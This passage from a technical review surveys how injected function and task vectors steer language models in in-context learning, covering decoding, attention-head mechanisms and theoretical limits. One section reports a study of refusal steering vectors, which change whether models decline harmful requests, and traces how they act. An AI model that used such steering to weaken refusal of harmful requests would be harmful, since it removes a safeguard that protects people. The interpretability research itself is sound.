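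where CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch. The failures don't come from a poor search. On all six tasks, the remaining divergence between the two sets of probabilities was at most 0.0052, where zero is a perfect match. For capitals, even the vector that matched the whole vocabulary to within 0.0019 did far worse than the function vector itself. Two vectors can therefore decode to nearly the same words and have very different effects. One reason may be that the last step normalizes its input, which discards the vector's length. Later layers may also respond to directions that barely affect the word probabilities.

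The decoded words are not always possible answers. The antonym vector decodes to "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal in general. The French vector decodes to fragments and stray symbols, yet injecting it often produces the right translation.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, asked whether injection works only when the model already has the answer in readable form. The study covered 12 tasks, including capitals, plurals and spelling a word backwards, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each vector is the average final-position state over prompts with five demonstrations, minus the average over the same queries with none, rather than a sum of head outputs. Nadaf added the vector to zero-shot prompts at the best layer and strength. Nadaf also ran zero-shot prompts *without* the vector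 and applied the model's last step to the state at every layer, a technique called the *logit lens*. This test checked whether the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens. Each method counted as working if it succeeded more than 10% of the time.

| 72 combinations of model and task | Lens finds the answer | Lens doesn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection works | 58 | 10 |
| Injection fails | 3 | 1 |

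When only one method worked, it was usually injection, though Nadaf had expected it to be the lens. For capitals in the base Llama model, injection succeeded 67% of the time on average over eight wordings of the prompt, and 88% with the best wording, while the lens never found more than 6% of the answers.

At the last layer, the lens is the model's own output. Its failure there means that the model rarely does the task without the vector, so in these ten cases the vector did more than strengthen an answer the model was already about to give. Nadaf also tried a corrected lens, which adjusts each layer's state to resemble the last layer's. It helped in only one of 14 cases (by a slightly different count), but a lens built to predict the last layer can hardly reveal an answer that the last layer lacks. A small neural network trained to read the answers did better, recovering information about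 them in five of the ten cases. In those five, the model's state already held information about the answer that the model wasn't using.

When Nadaf applied the lens *after* an injection, the model families seemed to differ. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the share of object colours detectable with the lens rose from 1% to 92%. In the base Llama model, at most 8% of capitals were detectable at any layer, even though injection worked. Nadaf suggests that the vector writes the answer into the stream in Mistral, but redirects attention or the MLPs in Llama and Gemma. A simpler explanation is that injection and the lens were scored differently. An injection usually counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens test covered only the answer's first token at the final position. If the injection had made the capital the next token, it would have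 been detectable at the last layer, so Llama probably often wrote something else first, such as "the city of".

Nadaf's vectors decode to almost no relevant tokens. On average, at most 3.5% of their top 50 tokens were correct answers to any query in the task, even for vectors that worked over 90% of the time. Todd and colleagues' capitals vector did decode to capitals, perhaps because it includes the outputs of later heads, which are closer to the form that the final step converts into tokens. Nadaf's capitals vectors worked best in Llama when injected around the fifth or sixth of 32 layers, so much of the network had yet to process them. They also needed to supply less information than a function vector injected into "big →", because every prompt named the task, as in "The capital of France is".

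### What injection adds to a head's output

Yang, Cho and colleagues worked out how the later attention heads respond to a vector. Suppose an experimenter adds $v$ to the stream at the final position $N$. A head in the next layer then receives $x_N + v$ there and the same states as before at every other position. If its attention weights stay the same, its output becomes

$$a'(N) = \sum_{j<N} A_{Nj}\,W_{OV}\,x_j + A_{NN}\,W_{OV}\,(x_N + v) = a(N) + A_{NN}\,W_{OV}\,v$$

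The injection therefore adds one term to a head's output, the attention weight times the OV matrix times the vector. A head that puts 40% of its attention on the last arrow writes an extra $0.4\,W_{OV}v$ into the stream, while a head that attends only to other positions writes nothing extra. Because the stream carries $v$ forward, the same applies to heads in every later layer.

In a prompt with demonstrations, the function-vector heads bring information to the final position from other positions. Here the heads read the injected vector at the same position they write to, which is unusual for attention heads. The OV circuit turns one vector into another without moving information between positions.

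The formula leaves out normalization and treats the attention weights as fixed. However, $v$ can change those weights because the head computes its query and one of its keys from the altered state.

To test whether these terms explain the effect of their trained vectors, which score much higher than extracted ones, Yang, Cho and colleagues added them up over all heads after the injection:

$$\theta_{OV} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} W_{OV}\,\theta$$

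They rescaled the sum to the length of the original vector $\theta$ and injected it at the same place. In Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered much of the gain in accuracy. It also worked in four of the seven other models they tried, but not in Llama 3 70B or in either size of Llama 2.

The sum only roughly approximates the mechanism. It leaves out the attention weights, so a head that doesn't attend to the final position counts as much as one that attends only to it. It also sends the already transformed vector through the same heads again. A more faithful version, which added each layer's terms at that layer, did worse. Yang, Cho and colleagues attribute this to differences in the residual stream's scale between layers. The result suggests that the OV circuits turn the vector in useful directions, but it doesn't show that this is how the original effect arises.

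A similar sum for the MLPs recovered far less, and adding it to the OV sum brought no further gain. But an MLP is nonlinear, so its response to $\theta$ alone can be quite different from the change $\theta$ causes when added to a full residual stream. These results are therefore only weak evidence that the MLPs matter little.

### Which heads matter after the injection

Removing heads gave more consistent results. Yang, Cho and colleagues scored each later head by the size of its output times the sensitivity of the right answer's probability $p$ to that output:

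$$|a| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}\right|$$

They called the top 10% *key heads* and set their outputs to zero. In all eight models, this lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of random heads did.

The key heads are most common in the layers just after the injection, which for Llama 3.1 8B was at layer 16 of 32. In five of the eight models, they become more common again in the last layers. Yang, Cho and colleagues suggest that the earlier heads take up the vector and the later ones turn its effects into an answer.

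The heads' attention fits the formula. Random heads attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, as heads commonly do when no other token is useful, so the extra term is close to zero. Key heads attend less to the first token and more to the last few, so $A_{NN}$ is larger and the vector has more effect on their output.

However, the score measures how much a head's whole output matters to the answer, including anything the head copies from the query, so it doesn't single out heads that use the vector. A head that copied "big" to the last arrow would score highly, and removing it would ruin the answer, even if its output didn't depend on the vector. The cluster just after the injection is better evidence of heads that use the vector, because it formed there in all eight models.

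### Freezing attention in a study of refusal

Another way to separate the two parts of a head is to let the vector affect only one of them. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this with steering vectors for refusal, which change whether a model declines a request. They made the vectors by subtracting the average state on harmless requests from the average state on harmful ones, and tested them in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

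For each new token, the first test ran the model without the vector and recorded its attention weights, then ran it with the vector but forced every head to use the recorded weights. A second test instead froze the values that the heads copy. A third subtracted the vector from the inputs to the value computation, and a fourth subtracted it from the inputs to the MLPs. These subtractions remove only the vector's direct effect on each component.

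| What the vector could not affect | Average loss in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Attention weights (QK) | 8.8 |
| Values (OV), directly or indirectly | 64.0 |
| Values, directly only | 47.0 |
| MLPs, directly only | 45.2 |

The vector thus acts mainly by changing what the heads copy, and hardly at all by changing where they attend. The third row corresponds to the extra term in the formula above, so that term accounts for most of the effect on the values. The MLPs have a much larger role in the last row than in Yang, Cho and colleagues' rebuilding test.

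Attention probably matters more for function vectors. Cheng and colleagues added their vector $s$ at every position in the prompt and the response. With attention weights that sum to one, a head's extra term is then

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,s = W_{OV}\,s$$

wherever the head attends. The vector also has less influence on the attention weights. Leaving aside normalization and information about position, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

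$$(x_i + s)^{\top}W_{QK}(x_j + s) = x_i^{\top}W_{QK}x_j + s^{\top}W_{QK}x_j + x_i^{\top}W_{QK}s + s^{\top}W_{QK}s$$

The last two terms are the same for every $j$, so the softmax cancels them. A function vector is present only at the final position, so the head's effect depends on the attention weight $A_{NN}$, which the vector can increase or decrease. Freezing the attention weights after injecting a function vector would show how much this matters.

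### A nearly linear path to the output

The OV circuits are linear, but the layers as a whole are not, because they include MLPs, normalization and the softmax. Yang, Cho and colleagues nevertheless found that a single matrix can describe much of what the later layers do to a trained vector. Writing $h_L$ for the last layer's state without the injection and $h'_L$ for the state with it, they looked for a matrix $W$ with

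$$W\theta \approx h'_L - h_L$$

Fitting a matrix takes more than one vector, so they injected many noisy versions of $\theta$, each with added noise half as long as $\theta$, and fitted $W$ to all of them. The task was to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. The directions $u_{\text{pos}}$ and $u_{\text{neg}}$ raise the probability of the two labels at the output. Injecting a vector along $W^{\top}(u_{\text{pos}} + u_{\text{neg}})$ should therefore raise both probabilities most strongly. At most layers, a vector in that direction worked about as well as the original $\theta$.

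They then split the matrix into a rotation $Q$ and a stretch $\Sigma$, so that $W = Q\Sigma$. The later layers mainly rotate vectors injected early, which decode to unrelated tokens before the rotation and to words related to the task after it. Vectors injected late already point towards the labels, and the remaining layers mainly change their length. For example, if the label direction is (0, 1), an early vector might be (1, 0), which the later layers must rotate by 90 degrees, while a late vector might be (0, 1), which they only have to lengthen.

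In Llama 3.1 8B, the change from one pattern to the other happens between layers 18 and 20. In ordinary prompts with eight demonstrations, the final-position state starts to align with the labels at the same depth.

The choice of task limits how far this result generalizes. The matrix $W$ is the same for every query, so $W\theta$ is one fixed shift. On film reviews, a fixed shift towards both labels can be enough, because the model's processing of the review can determine which label it outputs. A fixed shift can't be enough for antonyms, where the vector's effect has to depend on the query. A nearly linear path for sentiment labels is therefore compatible with Todd and colleagues' view that function vectors trigger nonlinear computation.

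### Answer labels in the vector's direction

If vectors for classification tasks work mostly by promoting the labels, vectors for tasks with the same labels should point in similar directions. Yang, Cho and colleagues trained five vectors for each of seven tasks and compared all 35. Vectors generally resembled only others for the same task, but those for the two sentence-pair datasets with the labels "true" and "false" also resembled each other.

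These datasets share both a rule and labels, but the vector does not carry the rule from one to the other, which suggests that the resemblance comes from the labels. A cleaner test would train vectors for the same rule with different labels, and for different rules with the same labels.

Yang, Cho and colleagues added a vector for translating English into French to one for changing masculine nouns to feminine. The sum made the model turn "actor" into "actrice" more often than demonstrations of the combined task did. Each vector seems to contribute a property of the answer, such as its language or gender, rather than a fixed list of labels. The model still has to find a word that has both properties and fits the query.

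Cosine similarity between vectors is also a poor guide to what they do. Nadaf took vectors for the same task from differently worded prompts and tested each on the other wordings. After accounting for the task, cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well the vectors transferred.

### Does injection recreate the natural state?

An injected vector could put the model into roughly the state that real demonstrations produce, or it could push the model towards the same answer from a state that never occurs in normal use. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*

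The researchers began with a case where an edit clearly does change the model's state. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves between eight states and write down the state after each move. Part of the state depends on the order of the moves. At one written state, they changed the model's internal representation of that part but left the text as it was. The model then applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one system of moves and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly.

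In the first system, a function vector built for the same model produced the intended next state 64% of the time, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the residual stream that the successful edit had changed. Quite different changes to the stream can therefore produce similar behaviour, though later layers might convert one change into the other.

Ordinary word tasks have no written state to edit, so Shih and colleagues compared the function vector with the model's own activations. They tested past-tense formation in Qwen2.5 7B and English-Spanish translation in Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 test prompts for each. Every prompt had a correct version and a shuffled-label version with the same words. Starting from the shuffled version, they made one of several changes at the final position and measured how much it shifted the model's preference towards the right answer over another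 answer from the same task. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect in the first row.

| Change to the final position of the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt, at the injection layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| State from the correct prompt, at the injection layer only | 1% | −2% |
| Function vector | 54% | 82% |
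| Function vector, shortened to the natural difference | 1% | 2% |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, same length | 18% | −32% |

The function vector that worked was much longer than the typical difference between the correct and shuffled prompts' states at the injection layer: 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. When the researchers shortened it to the length of that difference, it had almost no effect. So the injection does not recreate the state that correct demonstrations would produce at this layer.

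The choice of layer makes this less surprising. Shih and colleagues injected at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but the heads that supplied the vectors were in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen, and Llama's vector came from a single head in layer 13. In a normal run, the state at layer 7 or 8 can't include those heads' output because they haven't run yet. When that state is copied into the shuffled prompt, the heads still attend to the shuffled demonstrations afterwards. Hendel and colleagues overwrote the state at a middle layer and found that the new state usually did outweigh conflicting demonstrations. A fairer test of whether injection recreates a natural state would compare the two runs just after the function-vector heads have finished.

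The vectors are also very long because Shih and colleagues multiplied Qwen's by 15 and Llama's by 10, settings they chose for a strong effect. Todd and colleagues added theirs without a multiplier. In Qwen, a vector for another task worked at least as well at this strength, but in Llama only the right vector had a large effect. Perhaps adding many kinds of large vector makes Qwen rely less on the shuffled pairs, in which case we can learn little about the task from the Qwen result.

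To test whether the model quickly turns the vector into something more lasting, Shih and colleagues added vectors at the usual layer and subtracted them at a later one, keeping any changes the layers in between had made. In all 14 cases, from four tasks across the two models, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. This fits the OV account, in which heads in many layers read the vector directly from the residual stream. If the first few heads had rewritten the vector in another form, the effect could have survived an earlier subtraction.

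The researchers also checked whether the vector carries a general signal for "the correct answer". They used prompts in which one of two arbitrary labels stood for the right answer, then switched the labels. Without the vector, Qwen's answers followed the switch 93% of the time and Llama's 70%. The vector's effect didn't follow the switch, and on average it pushed slightly away from the right label. A vector that conveys "write the Spanish word" would not be expected to favour an arbitrary label that stands for that word, so this result is compatible with a representation of the task.

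### Shared heads and trained vectors

Yang, Cho and colleagues scored the later heads only after an injection, so it remains partly open whether prompted runs use the same ones. A direct test would also score the heads on a prompt with demonstrations and compare the two rankings.

Indirect evidence suggests that injected and ordinary runs differ in the middle layers and have more in common later. Just after an injection, the important heads attend to the end of the prompt, where the vector is, while function-vector heads in an ordinary prompt attend to the demonstrations' outputs. In later layers, Wessel found that an injected run still depends on the heads that retrieve the answer. The task-execution features that Kharlapenko and colleagues found in task vectors are also active in ordinary prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the state begins to align with the labels at the same depth in both runs,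 though different heads could be responsible in each.

Much of this account is based on trained vectors, and some of it may not apply to extracted ones. The extra term $A_{NN}W_{OV}v$ applies to both, because it follows from the design of the attention head. But which heads respond strongly, and what they write, depends on the vector.

The refusal study gives some reason to expect similar pathways. Cheng and colleagues compared their averaged vector with two trained ones at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more, and the connections found for one vector worked well for the others. If task vectors behave the same way, their path depends more on the layer and the task than on how the vector was made.

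That argument is strongest for injection at early and middle layers, where both function vectors and trained vectors work. Function vectors mostly fail when injected late, so they probably seldom rely on the stretching in Yang, Cho and colleagues' account. For middle layers, repeating the OV rebuilding test and the removal of key heads with a function vector instead of a trained one would settle much of the question.

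## Theory and test tasks that a single vector fails

Injected vectors work on some tasks and fail on others, and experiments so far only partly explain why. A theory of what the vector contains could predict the failures. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an injected task vector acts as a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the demonstrations in the original prompt. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper describes the vector more loosely, as one demonstration distilled from the originals.

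The conjecture makes two claims, one about how the vector forms and one about how the later layers use it, and either could be true without the other. Wang and colleagues found that sub-vectors add up in real models, which supports the claim about formation, but the claim about use is more doubtful.

### Reading examples as regression

Dong and colleagues derived the conjecture in a much simplified transformer that learns linear regression. Each prompt has its own hidden matrix $W$. The demonstrations are pairs of vectors with $y_i = Wx_i$, and the model must predict $Wx$ for a new input $x$. The attention is *linear*, meaning that the model uses the raw matching scores as weights, without a softmax.

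Suppose first that each token holds a whole pair. Earlier theoretical work found that the best single layer of this kind estimates the matrix, up to a constant factor, as

$$W' = \sum_i y_i x_i^{\top} = YX^{\top}$$

where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and outputs. Its prediction $W'x$ is a sum of the demonstrations' outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the query. This is also what one step of gradient descent on $W$ would give, starting from zero.

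In a real prompt, the input, the arrow and the output are separate tokens. Dong and colleagues therefore gave each demonstration three tokens, with a blank token standing for the arrow, and looked for weights at which the training loss is flat. They found a family of solutions in which the first layer joins each input to its output and also writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations at every arrow. With coefficients $\beta$ in that sum, the state at the arrow contains $X\beta$ and $Y\beta$. The models they trained developed weights of this form, although training need not end at any particular flat point. The researchers had fixed part of the structure beforehand.

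Injecting this state into a prompt that has only a query gives the later layers one demonstration to work with, whose input is $X\beta$ and whose output is $Y\beta$. The estimated matrix becomes

$$W' = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^{\top}$$

This matrix has rank one, so the prediction is always a scalar multiple of $Y\beta$, and the query affects only the scalar's size and sign.

The sums at the arrows did not improve accuracy in the simplified models, which did equally well with and without arrow tokens. Dong and colleagues suggest that the sums are a form of backup. When they added random token loss to the theory, the best solution weighted the demonstrations more evenly. If each token can also attend only to earlier ones, as in a language model, the weights should be larger for later demonstrations. The researchers saw a similar trend in a real model when they altered one demonstration at a time and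 measured how much the task vector changed.

### A case with two demonstrations

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be orthogonal unit-length inputs with outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$. Given both demonstrations, the model estimates $W' = y_1x_1^{\top} + y_2x_2^{\top}$. Because $x_1^{\top}x_2 = 0$, the model answers both queries correctly, with $W'x_1 = y_1$ and $W'x_2 = y_2$.

Now combine the two demonstrations into one, with equal weights of $1/\sqrt2$:

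$$W' = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(y_1+y_2)\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(x_1+x_2)^{\top} = \tfrac12\,(y_1+y_2)(x_1+x_2)^{\top}$$

$$W'x_1 = W'x_2 = \tfrac12\,(y_1+y_2)$$

Both queries return the same blend of the two outputs, so the vector doesn't distinguish the queries. Unequal positive weights $a$ and $b$ don't help much, because the predictions $a(ay_1+by_2)$ and $b(ay_1+by_2)$ differ only in length.

Weights of opposite sign help in this small case. With $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, the predictions are $\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)$ and $\tfrac12(y_2-y_1)$. Neither equals the right output, but a model that picks whichever of two equally long outputs matches better would answer both queries correctly. This fails with three or more answers, because all the predictions lie on one line and the model can reach only one answer for each of the line's two directions. A rank-one map can therefore handle a choice between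 two labels but not a task with many different answers.

### Tasks that run in both directions

To test the prediction in real models, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their inverses to form what they call *bijection tasks*. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model must switch the case of each letter, so the answer is "d". The researchers prove that a rank-one matrix can turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. This is because a rank-one matrix sends every vector to a multiple of one vector $u$, so $x$ and $y$ must both be multiples of $u$. Applying the matrix twice must return $x$, so the matrix can only multiply $x$ by $1$ or $-1$.

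The table gives accuracy in LLaMA 7B, with ten demonstrations in the prompt or with a task vector taken from such a prompt.

| Task | One direction: demonstrations / vector | Reverse direction: demonstrations / vector | Both mixed: demonstrations / vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| English and French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |
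| English and Italian | 84% / 78% | 82% / 74% | 70% / 47% |
| English and Spanish | 92% / 88% | 89% / 75% | 64% / 43% |
| Present and "-ing" form | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Present and past | 98% / 91% | 99% / 96% | 52% / 33% |
| Singular and plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
| Copying a letter | | | 100% / 98% |
| Antonyms | | | 83% / 73% |

Mixing the directions lowers accuracy on most tasks even with demonstrations, but much more with the vector. On the first seven tasks, the vector scores 19 to 45 points below demonstrations. On the mixed upper-case and lower-case task, the vector can lead the model to the right letter but doesn't specify the case, so accuracy is close to chance. The vector still works on copying and antonyms, which Dong and colleagues explain as the two exceptions in their proof, $y = x$ for copying and $y = -x$ for antonyms.

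The extraction method could cause the same failure even without a limit on rank. The prompt that supplies the vector ends with its own query. If that query is "D", the state at the last arrow may already specify "lower case", because the model was about to produce a lower-case letter. Injecting that vector into "k →" would give the wrong case, and over random pairs of queries the output would be correct about half the time. Sorting the errors by whether the source prompt's query was upper or lower case would show whether this happens.

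### Is the vector worth one demonstration?

Comparing the vector with one real demonstration tests the conjecture more directly. Dong and colleagues report both sets of results for two larger models but don't compare them directly. They took each vector from a prompt with ten demonstrations and injected it at whichever layer worked best.

| Kind of task | LLaMA 13B: one demonstration | LLaMA 13B: vector only | Pythia 12B: one demonstration | Pythia 12B: vector only |
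|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 69.5% | 68.8% | 61.8% | 63.3% |
| Letters and lists | 73.7% | 86.2% | 72.8% | 84.7% |
| Translation | 57.8% | 73.5% | 43.3% | 62.1% |
| Grammar and antonyms | 56.2% | 85.2% | 57.1% | 82.6% |
| Both directions mixed | 44.8% | 50.7% | 41.9% | 42.3% |

The vector helps almost exactly as much as one demonstration on facts, and on mixed directions in Pythia. It helps more than that on the other kinds of task, which fits the looser wording of the 2026 version. A blend of ten pairs would be less ambiguous than a single real pair, which can be misleading (as "let → let" is for the past tense).

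The mixed tasks may therefore fail for a simpler reason than rank. One demonstration can show "a → A" or "B → b" but not both, so it is not enough to identify the task as switching case.

If one vector acts as one demonstration, several should act as several. Dong and colleagues tried this by taking vectors from separate prompts and injecting one at each arrow of a prompt that also had real demonstrations. These are the results for LLaMA 13B on the mixed tasks:

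| Demonstrations in the prompt | No injection | Vector at the last arrow | A vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors add 1.3 to 2.1 points, except in Pythia 12B, where they add less than one. These gains are about as large as the variation between repeated trials. In a prompt with one demonstration, a second vector adds 1.3 points, while a second real demonstration adds nearly 12 points to the same prompt without injection. Dong and colleagues attribute the small gain to the model relying most on the last arrow, because only that arrow can attend to the whole prompt. This is plausible, but it also means that a vector at an earlier arrow does not count as a demonstration in the way the simplified model predicts.

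### Ordinary tasks are not rank-one either

Taken literally, the rank-one argument rules out several tasks that a single vector does well. Converting lower-case letters to upper case has 26 different answers, and a rank-one map can reach only two of them, yet the vector scores 91%. By the same argument, vectors should also fail at naming capital cities and translating words, but they do well on both.

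The exceptions for copying and antonyms don't hold, because the proof concerns only a single pair. For a single rank-one matrix to copy every letter of the alphabet, all 26 letters would have to be multiples of the same vector. For antonyms, "hot", "cold", "big" and "small" would all have to lie on one line. It is also hard to believe that "cold" is "hot" with the sign reversed, since the words share features such as being adjectives about temperature. The good results on these two tasks therefore count against the rank-one account of language models.

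In the simplified models, Dong and colleagues found that a task vector did about as well as one demonstration. They tested this only on tasks whose matrix $W$ had rank one, so a rank-one limit could not have shown up.

The linear model leaves out knowledge stored in the weights. Each prompt uses a new random matrix, and the demonstrations are the model's only source of information about it. A language model, however, has learned many antonyms during training. Its later layers can already map "big" to "small" and "hot" to "cold", so the vector only has to indicate that this is the mapping to use. The same vector can work for every query because the part that varies with the query is in the weights. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) develops a theory along these lines for factual recall, in which the model retrieves a task concept and combines it with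 the query.

This also explains why switching case differs from giving the opposite, even though applying either task twice returns the original input. "Opposite" is a single familiar relation that works in both directions. Switching case combines two familiar operations, "change to upper case" and "change to lower case", and little in training would lead a model to learn the combination as a third.

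The conjecture has lost its derivation but could still be true. In a language model, one real demonstration isn't limited to rank-one maps either, since "hot → cold, big →" can be enough to produce "small". A vector could therefore stand in for one demonstration, or for an unusually clear one, and still work on antonyms. Losing the derivation also doesn't affect the claim that the vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the demonstrations. The rank-one limit may still apply to any part of a mapping that the weights don't contain and the vector must therefore encode by itself.

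The vectors' contents only partly fit this reading. A vector that contained a blend of the demonstrations' outputs, $Y\beta$, should decode to words like those outputs, and Dong and colleagues use this to explain why many vectors do. This explanation fits Todd and colleagues' capitals vector but not their antonym vector, which decodes to words such as "negate" that describe the relation and would be an odd result of blending example answers.

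### Rules that the weights don't already hold

If a vector selects a mapping that the model has already learned, it should fail when the prompt defines a new one. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compared the two kinds of task. In the familiar tasks, the model recalls facts or gives antonyms, while in the new ones it labels inputs 0 or 1 by an arbitrary rule, for example 1 for strings of more than five characters, or for points $(x, y)$ with $y$ at least as large as $x$. No single demonstration can show where the boundary between the labels lies.

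They first injected a task vector into a prompt without demonstrations, in the usual way. In a second experiment, they used a prompt whose demonstrations had random labels and replaced the state at each demonstration's answer with the corresponding state from a prompt with correct labels. This supplies one state per demonstration and leaves the model to combine them. The table shows LLaMA 7B results for the better of two versions of each method, one using states from a single prompt and the other using states averaged over many prompts.

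| Task | Demonstrations | One task vector | One state per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| String length, simple strings | 79% | 63% | 66% |
| String length, random characters | 80% | 56% | 65% |
| Digit of 5 or more | 69% | 63% | 68% |
| Points in a plane, 16 demonstrations | 67% | 53% | 55% |
| Antonyms | 86% | 79% | 81% |
| Capitals | 86% | 92% | 83% |
| Language of a place | 82% | 79% | 85% |
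| Religion of a person | 87% | 71% | 92% |

Guessing between the labels would score 50% on the first four tasks. The vector recovers about two thirds of the demonstrations' gain over guessing on digits, but less than half on the other three. It comes much closer to the demonstrations on the familiar tasks. Rank is probably not what limits the vector on the first four tasks, since their rules need only two answers, which a rank-one map can in principle provide.

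Erasing the states at the demonstrations' answers supports the same conclusion. On capitals, accuracy held up until Zheng and colleagues had erased all of these states, so any one pair was enough to identify the task. With the string-length rule, accuracy fell a little with each answer they erased, as expected if every pair adds information about the boundary.

The pattern has exceptions that the researchers can't explain. In Vicuna 7B, a relative of LLaMA, the averaged vector scored 78% on digits and 80% on points, better than the same model scored with demonstrations. In two Pythia models, the vector reached only about 14% on antonyms. The researchers suggest that averaging works because the states at the answers become alike when the task is familiar, so a single average can represent them. But this doesn't explain why, when they averaged those states over the demonstrations in a prompt,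 LLaMA 7B's accuracy dropped to zero on every familiar task and stayed at 66% on the simple string rule.

*One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026), a much larger survey, also found that some tasks need more than one vector. It tested Llama 3 8B on 3,096 tasks, each with 30 input-output pairs. How well a vector worked depended strongly on the type of task, and complex tasks relied on several vectors for separate parts of the task.

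### Heads for recognition and heads for learning

Researchers who study prompting without examining a model's internals have long drawn a related distinction between *task recognition*, working out which labels are possible, and *task learning*, working out which inputs go with which labels. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for attention heads that do each job in six models, using seven text classification datasets and eight demonstrations per prompt.

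At the model's output, each label $y$ has a direction $u_y$ that raises its probability. Let $a$ be a head's output at the final position, $P$ the projection onto the space that the label directions span, and $y^*$ the right label. The two scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a^{\top}(u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

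The recognition score measures how strongly a head writes in the label directions, regardless of which labels they represent. The learning score measures how far this output favours the correct label over the others. In an invented example, "positive" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and the third dimension holds everything else. On a positive review, head A writes (3, 3, 0) and head B writes (2, −2, 4). Head A has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of zero, while head B has a recognition score of 2.8 and a learning score of 1.4.

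Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of heads on each score. Removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were one of the labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads cut that share by only about 10 points, but lowered accuracy by about 30 points. The recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations and overlap a good deal with induction heads. The learning heads attend mostly to the query and vary more across datasets.

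This result follows partly from how the scores are defined, because a head can only get a high recognition score by promoting the labels, and removing such a head is bound to make the labels less likely. A test with scrambled text is more independent. When the researchers shuffled the characters in the demonstrations' texts, so that the pairs no longer showed a usable mapping, removing the learning heads made almost no difference, while removing the recognition heads still hurt performance badly.

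Another test is harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had little effect. They take this to mean that the prompt now requires a different set of labels, which these heads don't handle. But if the heads read the possible labels from the demonstrations, they should also work with new ones. The heads may instead depend on label words that the model already associates with the task, which would make recognition in this narrow sense closer to selecting a known task.

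Averaging would explain much of why vectors built from the recognition heads worked better on these datasets than vectors built from the learning heads. In the example, head B would write (−2, 2, 4) on a negative review. Its average over the two kinds of review is (0, 0, 4), which contains no information about the labels, whereas head A's average is still (3, 3, 0). The usual method of making a function vector therefore favours recognition.

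### A second vector for the rest of the prompt

Another limitation of the usual vector is that it affects only the final position. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) addresses this by adding two vectors to the token embeddings, before the first layer. A *readout vector* goes to the final token and to the template tokens that introduce the answer. A *context vector* goes to most of the other tokens, including the query. In "big →", the arrow would receive the readout vector and "big" the context vector.

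The context vector can therefore change how the model processes the query from the first layer on, as contextualization does in a full prompt.

Ding and colleagues train both vectors on labelled examples, with the model's weights frozen. They justify having two with an estimate of how much a small change to the embeddings can reduce the loss. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss at token $t$. If the tokens in a set $S$ all share one vector, and the whole change has length $\rho$, the largest reduction is approximately

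$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{|S|}}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{t\in S} g_t \Big\rVert$$

Take two tokens with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). A shared vector can reduce the loss by $\rho$, while separate vectors with the same total length can reduce it by $1.41\rho$. In the tested models, the gradients of the tokens around the answer were also nearly at right angles to those of the remaining tokens.

They used Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks and five language models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. Average accuracy was as follows:

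| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 12.5% |
| Function vector | 48.2% |
| One demonstration | 64.3% |
| Task vector | 75.8% |
| Five demonstrations | 86.8% |
| Fifteen demonstrations | 90.8% |
| Readout and context vectors | 91.5% |

Here too, the task vector helps more than one demonstration does in all five models, but less than five demonstrations do. The two trained vectors match fifteen demonstrations, but Ding and colleagues trained them on up to 256 labelled queries per task, which is far more information than any of the prompts contained.

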